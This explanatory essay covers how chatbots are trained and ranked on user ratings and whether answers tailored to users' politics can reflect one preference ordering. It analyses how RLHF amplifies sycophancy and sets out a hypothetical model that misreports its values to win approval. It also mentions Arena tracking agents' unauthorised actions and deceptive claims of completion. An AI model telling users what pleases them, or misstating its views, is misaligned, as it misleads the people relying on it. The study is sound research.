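# Training chatbots on user ratings and whether their stated values shift with the user

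## User ratings, arena rankings and preference orderings

Companies train chatbots, and compare them with rival models, partly on what people say they like. A person may press a thumbs-up button under an answer, pick the better of two answers, or vote on a public website that ranks models. The people who give these ratings disagree about politics, religion and many other subjects, which raises the question of whether the resulting chatbot expresses the same values to everyone or different values to different kinds of user.

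Tailoring means giving different answers to the same question depending on what the context reveals about the user. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the message, earlier turns of the conversation, any stored memory of the user and the developer's instructions. For example, suppose two residents of a city ask the same chatbot what the council should do with a budget surplus. One has mentioned that he votes conservative and wants a property tax cut, while the other has mentioned that she organises tenants and wants the money to go to public housing. The chatbot is tailoring its answers if it tells him that the tax cut is the sensible choice and tells her that housing is.

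In the case as told, the chatbot changed its stated value, meaning what a model says is good, right or preferable when it gives an opinion or advice. It would have changed only its tone if it had advised both residents to pay down the city's debt, speaking to him of prudence and to her of protecting next year's services. "If lower taxes are your priority, the cut is the sensible course" is advice about means, and the chatbot could offer the tenants' organiser a parallel sentence without contradicting itself. But if it tells him flatly that the cut is the best use of the money, it can't tell her that something else is without contradicting itself.

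The opinions a model gives users don't settle what it would pick if it had to choose, such as when it has a tool that files one of three budget proposals with the council. Economists call the preferences inferred from such choices revealed preferences. The model might praise the tax cut to one resident and housing to another, then file the debt proposal for both. It might also give both residents a neutral summary but file a different proposal for each. Revealed preferences therefore have to be measured separately from stated values, which an experiment can record as opinions in conversation, and from tone, which it can score as warmth or formality.

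### How developers and arenas collect ratings

A developer or its contractor shows a paid annotator a prompt with two or more candidate answers, and the annotator marks the best one, usually under written guidelines. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investor research, the contractor Scale AI has paid its workers per labelling task, while Mercor charges AI laboratories $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade answers. These judgements are used mainly for training. The annotator is usually judging answers to someone else's question, and so is seldom the person an answer might be tailored to.

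Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. The best-known site of this kind opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. As of November 2026, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt, two models with hidden names answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt. The new models also receive the earlier conversation, though LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes are the first in their session. Votes cast after the names appear do not affect the ranking, nor do votes in the site's side-by-side mode, where visitors choose the models, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena reports more than 82 million votes in total and an audience of more than 10 million people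 a month.

These votes are mainly used for the public ranking, but they also reach developers. Arena's *How It Works* says the company shares some of visitors' feedback with developers to help build "better models for people like you". Developers may also enter unreleased models under code names. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, such a model normally stays up until it has at least 1,000 votes, and the developer receives the result privately along with conversation data. The rules also allow a developer to test several variants before making any of them public, so arena votes can influence which version it releases.

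The remaining channel is the product itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, describes two uses for user reactions in ChatGPT. To help decide whether to launch a model, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs up and down, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they use it. It also used thumbs data as an additional signal when training the withdrawn update.

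Some systems collect comparisons during ordinary chats. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that occasionally interrupts a chat and prompts the user to compare the current model's response with one from a randomly selected rival.

### Turning votes into scores

A plain average of win rates ignores how strong each model's opponents were, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a formula that turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that a voter prefers one of them. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

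P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two models with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. The prediction depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes how the site calculates the scores. Each battle becomes a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others, along with which side won. A logistic regression then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

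Leaderboards usually stretch these scores onto the Elo scale familiar from chess, where the formula reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A 100-point gap gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A 200-point gap gives about 76%. Gaps near the top of a table are often smaller. In the worked example that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboard, the first model has 1,124 points and the tenth has 1,061, so the first would be expected to beat the tenth about 59% of the time.

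The basic formula has no term for the voter. A 64% win rate for A over B could mean that every voter chooses A 64% of the time, or that 64% of voters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Both populations produce the same score, so the conservative and the tenants' organiser affect one shared set of scores even if they want opposite things.

### What Arena does to the votes in 2026

Arena cleans the votes before it fits the formula, as its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes. It limits the number of samples from the most frequently repeated 0.5% of prompts, which removes around 10% of votes. It uses a language model to flag conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering, and drops them (less than 4% of the total). Since September 2025, it has also removed voters with statistically anomalous patterns. Arena then weights battles in inverse proportion to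 how often they appear, so that heavily exposed models do not dominate the fit.

In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from converted direct chats. In a direct chat, a visitor talks to one chosen model, and since March Arena had turned 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. These battles include the earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Arena observed that the votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns, so it added a term for each bias to the regression.

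To control for style, Li and colleagues added terms to the regression for differences between the two answers in length and in their use of headings, bold type and lists. These terms help estimate how much presentation contributed to a win. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added terms for emoji and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. None of these terms measures whether an answer agreed with the voter's own opinion, so the regression doesn't correct for agreement when someone who wants a tax cut votes for the answer that supports one.

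Arena now uses other measures alongside human votes. According to its *Product Changelog*, it added an optional factuality ranking in July 2026. Arena samples battles, extracts claims that can be checked on the web, and has search agents estimate the probability that each is true. It would check a claim about the president's age, for example, but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. By default, factuality has a weight of 25% and human votes 75%. In June, Arena started a separate ranking for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, based partly on behaviour such as file downloads and retries. In October it added an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion.

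### Reward models and tuning

Training a chatbot requires judgements on far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that the person chose as they did. If the preferred answer scores one point higher and the scores are not rescaled, that probability is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. Because the score depends on both the prompt and the answer, the same answer can score differently after different prompts.

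Arena's AutoEval service, which went live on 30 July 2026, trains a reward model on millions of the site's votes. Arena uses the model's scores in place of human votes to rank newly released models until enough human votes come in. Developers use the same kind of score as a training target.

In that second use, the chatbot under training is called the policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Repeating these steps over many rounds is reinforcement learning. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because training without one can produce text that reads badly despite its high scores.

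Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar aim but trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, with no scoring loop. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a small-scale experiment with this method. The researchers collected 128,000 answers to 8,000 prompts and had nine reward models each pick a preferred answer to each prompt. They used DPO to tune a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each set of picks, then put the tuned versions on the arena for people to judge.

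Whether users like an answer is only one of the signals used to train current chatbots. OpenAI also lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (the company's written rules for model behaviour), and it notes that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Developers can produce some signals automatically, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. They can get others from AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade or compare answers. Neither a test suite nor a fact-checker can decide which of the two residents in the budget question is right about the surplus, but an AI judge can still grade an answer against written rules, such as rules on even-handedness.

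### What a preference ordering requires

A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of options. Complete means that for any two options, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitive means that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

If a model choosing among the city's three options picks housing over debt repayment and debt repayment over the tax cut, transitivity requires it to pick housing over the tax cut. If it picks the tax cut instead, its choices form a cycle. No ranking can match them, because the model rejected whichever option is ranked first in one of the pairs. A chatbot that declines to compare housing with the tax cut has a different defect, an incomplete ranking.

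Three options are too few for a serious test of transitivity. They make three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, of which six match a ranking and two are circular, so a program that tossed a coin for every pair would look transitive three times in four. Scores can also mislead, because they produce a complete and transitive ranking even when the choices behind them were not transitive. Arena gives each model a unique rank by score and reports the range of ranks that the statistical uncertainty allows. Yet a majority of voters could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the regression would still return one score for each. Researchers who fit scores to a chatbot's own choices will also always get a ranking, so the evidence that the chatbot has ordered preferences is how well the scores predict its choices.

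One preference ordering holds across users only if the model makes the same choices whoever asks. A researcher could offer the model the same three budget options in the conservative's conversation and in the tenants' organiser's. If it ranks housing first, debt second and the tax cut third both times, one ordering covers both users, even if its tone differs. If it reverses the list for the conservative, its choices may still be consistent within each conversation, so testing for transitivity inside a single conversation would not reveal the switch. A test has to compare the model's choices across users, with identically worded options and repeat runs for the same user to show how much the choices vary by chance.

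## Why training on ratings can favour answers fitted to the user

Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's users favour a policy and 40% oppose it. When they ask about it, they give a thumbs up 80% of the time if the answer agrees with them, 50% if it disagrees and 70% if it is neutral. A chatbot that always favours the policy then gets a thumbs up 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time. One that always opposes it gets 62%, one that always stays neutral gets 70%, and one that matches each user's side gets 80%.

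The chatbot can gain the extra 0.10 only if the context reveals which side the user is on. If it identifies a user's side correctly with probability q, taking that side earns an average of 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q), which is more than 0.70 when q exceeds two-thirds. Knowing that 60% of users favour the policy isn't enough, so a neutral answer is best for someone who has revealed nothing. But the chatbot can gain even if the context reveals only some users' sides. If it revealed the side of one user in five, matching those users and staying neutral with the rest would earn an average of 0.72. If it revealed the side of only 2%, the average would still rise to 0.702.

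These results depend on how much users like neutral answers. If neutral answers got a thumbs up only 60% of the time, a chatbot with no information about the user would get the best ratings by siding with the majority. If they got a thumbs up 85% of the time, tailoring answers to the user would never get better ratings than staying neutral.

### How a bias in ratings reaches the policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when training makes a model agree with its users more often. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the prompt states or implies. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for tuning a policy against a reward model.

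They start from the usual training objective. For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and π_base is the base policy, meaning the model before this stage of training. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's. The number β sets the strength of optimisation: the larger it is, the less the objective penalises moving away. The best policy has a closed form,

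π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales.

Now let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The average of g is the model's rate of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes it by

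Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z(x),

with the covariance taken over answers from the base policy. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers carry larger weights, on average, than the others. If p is the base rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and non-agreeing answers, the change equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x).

When β is small, the direction of the change depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. With stronger optimisation (larger β), a few very high scores can reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 to 0.5. Yet at β = 1, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree only about 15% of the time afterwards, because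 training greatly increases the share of corrections that score 5.

The gap in scores comes only from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer, so Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' bias on these mixed pairs. For each pair, they convert the probability P that a rater prefers the agreeing answer to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), then average over all such pairs to get the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices correctly, this statistic equals the mean reward gap.

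For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(5 × 0.405), about 7.6. A model that agreed half the time before training then agrees about 88% of the time, well above the 60% rate at which raters preferred agreement.

A majority preference for agreement isn't always enough to make the gap favour agreement. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because those agreeing answers are absurd. They still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.1, so the gap favours correction.

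The Bradley-Terry formula does not always fit either. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters' choices favour agreement but the fitted scores disfavour it. They also show how large the bias must be to rule this out. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions miss them by 2 percentage points on average, a bias above about 0.22 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. The bias of 0.405 in the example exceeds that threshold.

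### Agreeing with both sides

The bias statistic is calculated for each prompt, and it can be positive for prompts that express opposite stances on the same topic. In the budget question, if raters prefer the answer that backs the tax cut by 60 to 40 on the conservative's prompt, and the answer that backs housing by the same margin on the tenants' organiser's prompt, both gaps are 0.405. The same round of training can then raise agreement from 50% to 88% for both residents. Balancing the training data between conservative and left-wing prompts would not cancel this out, because the reward model learns to score how well the answer matches the prompt.

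The covariance theorem applies to any bounded feature of an answer, so it covers agreement with the user on contested values as well as on factual mistakes. The paper's sycophancy measure counts only agreement with mistakes. If a chatbot endorsed the tax cut to one resident and housing to the other, the measure would not detect it.

The p(1 − p) term also limits the effect. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification almost disappears when the base policy is confident, since p is then close to 0 or 1. In the example, a model that agreed 1% of the time before training would agree about 7% of the time afterwards. But this limit weakens as optimisation gets stronger. At β = 20, with the same gap, the model's rate of agreement would rise from 1% to 97%.

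### Scores from public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement higher than correction, using factual questions from existing benchmarks that they adapted so that the user is mistaken. One prompt asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and the user adds that he thinks the answer is yes but isn't sure. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct it. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

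Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for the three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the other prompts, corrections scored higher, so optimising against the same reward models should make agreement rarer there.

The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and fell on those where they had favoured correction. This result is partly built in, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. However, the score gaps used to sort the prompts came from answers that other models had been instructed to write, and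 they still predicted the results for answers that a separate model wrote without such instructions. A version of that separate model tuned by reinforcement learning also agreed with mistaken users more often than the original did.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two instructions probably changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. The figure may also not apply to deployed systems, which often use much larger reward models. Because every question had a correct answer, the figure does not estimate how often reward models favour answers that match a user's politics.

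### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward. When the prompt contains a false belief and the answer endorses it, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the 60% example this works out at 0.405, which cancels the gap and leaves the model agreeing half the time. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the corrected one is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it preserves as much as possible of the rest of the training.

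Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest using one shared penalty. They did not train a model with it, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. A developer would also need a reliable detector of agreement, but neutral wording is hard to tell from a soft endorsement. Even a penalty that worked perfectly would leave in place whatever agreement the base policy already showed.

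The penalty is harder still to apply to contested values. Nobody can label the conservative's or the tenants' organiser's priority a false belief, so the penalty as defined would never apply to either. A developer could instead penalise agreement with any opinion the user states, but that would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

### When the reward model cannot see who is rating

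A reward model usually gets no information about the rater beyond what is in the prompt. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count when data is unlimited and pairs are chosen uniformly. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

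Borda count can give a different winner from average approval. If each person in the 60/40 population from the thumbs-up example always chooses the answer they are more likely to give a thumbs up, supporters rank the favouring answer first, the neutral answer second and the opposing answer last, and opponents rank them in reverse. The favouring answer then beats each of the others 60% of the time. The neutral answer beats the opposing answer 60% of the time and the favouring answer 40% of the time, averaging 50%. Training on these comparisons would therefore put the favouring answer first, although the neutral answer earns more thumbs up.

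The comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. Supporters like the favouring answer only slightly more than the neutral one (80% versus 70%), while opponents like it much less (50% versus 70%). The comparisons would carry some of this information if people sometimes chose the answer they liked less, and did so more often when they liked the two almost equally.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits most users slightly but deprives low-income students of information they need to pay for college.

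Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the opponents in the example claimed to prefer the neutral answer to the opposing one, the neutral answer's average would rise to 70%, above the favouring answer's. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that raters may disagree about an answer for reasons missing from the model's input.

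Another possible hidden variable is the rater's condition at the time of rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that stressful working conditions could shift what annotators reward. They describe a plan for testing this but report no results. If many annotators shift in the same direction, averaging over more of them won't remove the bias. Such a shift could change the model's answers without tailoring them to the user, since it need not be related to the user's beliefs.

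A prompt can reveal which side the rater is on. If the supporters in the example said in their prompts that they favoured the policy, and the opponents said that they opposed it, the reward model could learn to rank the favouring answer first for supporters and the opposing answer first for opponents. Whether training on ratings pushes a model towards the majority's taste or towards tailoring therefore depends partly on how much information the reward model has about the rater.

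### What each rating channel reveals

Ratings from paid annotators who judge answers to other people's questions reveal the least about what those people prefer. Suppose annotators with the same 60/40 split rate the policy answers by their own opinions. A chatbot that matches the view of each prompt's author then receives an average rating of 0.68 for answers favouring the policy and 0.62 for answers opposing it, or 0.656 overall. A neutral chatbot would receive 0.70, so tailoring answers to the author no longer improves ratings.

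Quality control can push the data further towards average taste. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of comparisons, the researchers collected three to five independent judgements of each pair, filtered out outliers and kept the three that agreed most. If five annotators from the 60/40 population each backed their own side equally strongly, this rule would keep three votes for the majority view 68% of the time. The filter removes careless ratings, but it can't distinguish them from minority opinions.

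Independent annotators, who didn't write the prompt, can still reward agreement with the user who did. They may think a supportive answer is kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that human comparisons favour answers matching the user's beliefs, and they distinguish this preference from self-agreement, in which raters favour answers that match their own views. Self-agreement should matter most when users rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater then shares the prompt's stance. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent labelling.

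Some paid raters also judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. For the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked answers by their own opinions and values, first for set prompts and then for prompts they wrote. Data of this kind could help test the conjecture, since the same people rated answers to both kinds of prompt.

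Arena is designed so that the visitor who writes a prompt also votes on the answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the models' names stops visitors from judging a model by its reputation. The models can still read everything the visitor writes, though most of it has little to do with politics. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to classify user messages in 4.3 million public conversations, including 991,075 from Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site in 2023. Only 3.9% of those 991,075 contained anything political, even though the definition of politics included questions about government forms and services.

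Users who discussed politics also rarely stated their views. Across all the conversations Zu studied, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or explanation, and 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument. Longer conversations revealed more, as they were more often political. On the arena and demonstration sites, the political share rose from 2.9% of conversations with one user message to 14.3% of those with eleven or more. Most arena votes come after a single exchange, so the conversation behind a typical vote contains little evidence of the voter's political side.

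Users can reveal their political side without discussing politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to guess whether forum users were Republicans or Democrats. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing would get about 0.5. From single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. When they combined its most confident guesses about each person, using only texts from non-political categories, the scores were 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit.

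If the scores are treated roughly as hit rates, those for single texts fall just short of the two-thirds that a chatbot would need in the thumbs-up example, and the combined scores exceed it. The comparison is loose because debaters and Reddit commenters may reveal more than people who ask a chatbot for help, and the Reddit sample consisted of users whose comments were well received in partisan communities. Still, it suggests why a long history matters more than a single prompt, since several weak clues can add up to a usable guess.

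Product feedback can come with information about the user who gave it. The person who presses thumbs up in ChatGPT usually asked the question, and the model may have answered with access to stored memories or custom instructions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used these two features to give ChatGPT statements from three invented users. The statements implied political leanings for two of the users without naming them, and the third user was neutral. ChatGPT's answers to eight further questions aligned with the leanings it could infer. The study was small and qualitative, but it shows that political leanings implied by stored information can affect later answers. If the developer also includes this information in the reward model's input, the reward model can learn which answers please which kind of user.

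Users do not always prefer answers that use what a chatbot knows about them. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one that drew on memories about them and one that did not. Under ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%, and judged the rest about equal. When the model was told to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The study tested personalisation in general, on pairs selected because memory made a substantial difference, so the result does not show that people dislike hearing their own opinions back.

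The study also found that AI judges and existing reward models picked the answers with memory substantially more often than the users did. A developer who trained on those automatic scores could end up with a chatbot that personalises its answers more than its users want.

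## Whether tailored answers can still express one preference ordering

If the chatbot in the budget question tells the conservative resident that a tax cut is better than public housing, and tells the tenants' organiser the opposite, no ranking of the two policies fits both statements. The chatbot could still have a single preference ordering if it ranks something other than policies.

### Describing an option together with its user

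A defender of the chatbot could reply that it ranks combinations of a statement and a listener. There are four: praising the tax cut to a tax-cut supporter, praising housing to a housing supporter, and the two mismatched combinations. An ordering that ties the matching combinations for first place and the mismatched ones for last is complete and transitive, and the chatbot follows it with both residents.

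Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines this strategy as a general defence of transitivity. When someone's choices seem to form a cycle, the defender describes the options in more detail until the cycle disappears. Sometimes the finer description is plainly the right one. Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses between two desserts and the host keeps the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one out of politeness. These choices form a cycle if the options are described only as fruit, but not if taking the big apple is described as leaving the host with the smaller one.

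The trouble is that the strategy works for any behaviour whatever. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a general recipe. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define a utility function (a score for how good each option is) as

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the policy maximises U. For a chatbot, h is the context and a is the answer. Whatever the chatbot tells the two residents, some U of this kind fits its answers, and ranking answers by U gives a complete and transitive ordering.

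Shah applies the recipe to a robot that constantly twitches and to an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter A. Both maximise some utility function, though neither seems to prefer anything in the ordinary sense. Shah is arguing against the claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI must pursue goals, and concludes that calling a system a utility maximiser is vacuous if the utility function can cover whole histories. Under the same condition, it is vacuous to say that a chatbot that tailors its answers has a preference ordering.

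Chatbots usually sample their answers, so they can give different answers to the same context. The recipe can handle this if U assigns a score of 1 to every answer that has some chance of appearing. But a language model typically gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so nearly every answer scores 1 and the ordering ranks them all equally.

### How finely options may be distinguished

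The philosopher John Broome raised the same problem for human preferences in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). He considers the view, which he takes from David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences, such as cyclical ones, are irrational. In Mamou's reconstruction, Broome argues that this moderate position collapses unless something limits how people may describe their options.

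In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. He denies that this is a cycle. He says staying home when he could have gone mountaineering looks cowardly, but staying home when he could have visited Rome does not, so these are two different options. He ranks staying home instead of visiting Rome first, then visiting Rome, then mountaineering, and staying home instead of mountaineering last. If everyone may draw distinctions like this, transitivity rules nothing out, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

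In the budget question, the requirement rules out less as the options are distinguished more finely. Three budget options give three pairwise choices for each of the two residents, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of choice. Only 6 of these fit one ranking of the policies for both residents. If the tax cut offered to the conservative and the tax cut offered to the organiser count as different options, each resident can have a separate ranking, and 6 × 6 = 36 patterns fit. If an option also changes with the alternative on offer, as Maurice's does, all 64 fit.

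Mamou describes two remedies that Broome suggests. The first treats outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction but requires indifference between outcomes when their difference gives no good reason for a preference. Under either remedy, we have to ask whether the user's politics give the chatbot a good reason to prefer one answer to another.

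Whether a tax cut is the best use of the city's money doesn't depend on who is asking, though the user's politics can justify a change in tone or in advice about how to reach a goal. If a chatbot flatly tells one resident that the tax cut is best and tells the other that it isn't, Broome's remedies can't restore a single ordering of what the chatbot says is best.

A Humean would object that this lets outsiders decide which differences should matter to an agent. Mamou defends the moderate Humean by arguing that decision theory already assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and does not determine whether that description is legitimate. On this view, one has to establish whether the difference matters to the agent. Mamou discusses a test by the philosopher James Dreier, who would ask whether Maurice prefers "staying home instead of going to Rome" to "going mountaineering".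 Mamou finds the test unreliable, partly because Maurice could never face that choice in practice.

A researcher can come closer to giving a chatbot such a choice. While talking to it herself, with neither resident in the conversation, she could give it two letters, one praising the tax cut and one praising housing, and ask it to decide which letter each resident receives. If it sends each resident the letter they agree with, and does the same with other pairs of people and topics, that is evidence that it ranks answers together with their recipients. If it sends both residents the same letter, the finer description fits its answers in conversation but not this choice.

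Simplicity also helps separate a real ordering from an empty one. Shah grants that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave as if it had goals, because such a function must be fairly simple. "Tell users that what they favour is best" is a simple rule that predicts what the chatbot will tell a third resident who wants a new library, while Shah's recipe predicts nothing about the library until the chatbot has answered. An ordering can therefore explain tailored answers if the researcher fixes the description of the options in advance and the ordering then predicts new choices.

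### Four readings of a tailoring model

At least four accounts of the chatbot could explain the residents' conversations, and they predict different behaviour elsewhere.

On the fixed-values reading, the model ranks the policies the same way for both residents, and the context changes only its tone, emphasis and advice about means. A flat contradiction between the two conversations would count against this reading, unless the model is misreporting its values to one of the residents.

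On the approval reading, the model's one aim is to win the user's approval. It ranks answers by the user's likely reaction and is indifferent between the policies except where they affect that reaction.

On the several-orderings reading, the context selects which ranking the model uses. The model ranks the tax cut first for its own sake in the conservative's conversation, and does the same with housing in the organiser's. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* defends a similar view about trained agents in general. It describes values as context-dependent influences on decisions, strengthened or weakened by reinforcement, which doesn't lead us to expect one utility function to operate in all contexts.

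If the model has no preference ordering, its answers depend on wording, option order and chance, and no ranking predicts them well, even within one kind of context.

| Test | Fixed values | Approval | Several orderings | No stable ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's view is hidden | Same ranking as when it is known | Neutral, or the majority's side, whichever is likelier to please | The ranking that other cues, or the default persona, select | Answers vary with wording and chance |
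| No rater is present | No change | Tailoring stops or becomes erratic | Tailoring continues while the cues remain | No systematic change |
| The model must act at a cost | Pays for the same policy with every user | Pays only if the user will find out and approve | Pays for a different policy in different contexts | Stated opinions predict its choices poorly |
| The question is repeated in a fixed context | Same ranking | Same answer, the one likeliest to please | Same ranking, or a mixture if the context doesn't settle which applies | Rankings change between runs |

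Hiding the user's view is the easiest of these tests to run, but a neutral answer could come from a model that values neutrality or from one that seeks approval but doesn't know which side to take. To tell these apart, the researcher has to reveal the view in a second run and see whether the ranking changes.

Removing the rater is harder because the model has to be able to tell that nobody will judge its answer, for instance when it is processing files overnight. Training on ratings may also have given the model a habit of writing the kind of answer people approve of, even if it doesn't aim to get approval. That habit would persist with no rater present, which would make the model look as if it had several preference orderings. A better way to separate the two explanations is to test a user who rewards answers that oppose his politics. Suppose the conservative says that he gives his highest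 ratings to answers that argue against him. A model that seeks approval should now make the case for housing, while one whose ranking follows conservative cues should still prefer the tax cut.

Praising a proposal takes the model little effort, so a better test of its preferences is whether it will use extra steps to act on them. Suppose the model has a fixed number of steps for a day's work, and filing the tax-cut proposal takes five more steps than filing the housing one. If it files the tax cut for the conservative even though he will never learn which proposal it chose, the choice is hard to explain as an attempt to win his approval. If it files the housing proposal for both residents, its praise of the tax cut didn't reflect a ranking strong enough to outweigh five steps.

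Different interpretations may also fit the same model's behavior on different subjects. The model could have fixed values about slavery, seek approval when it judges a user's poems, and have no stable ranking of pizza toppings.

### Three consistent personas that make a cycle

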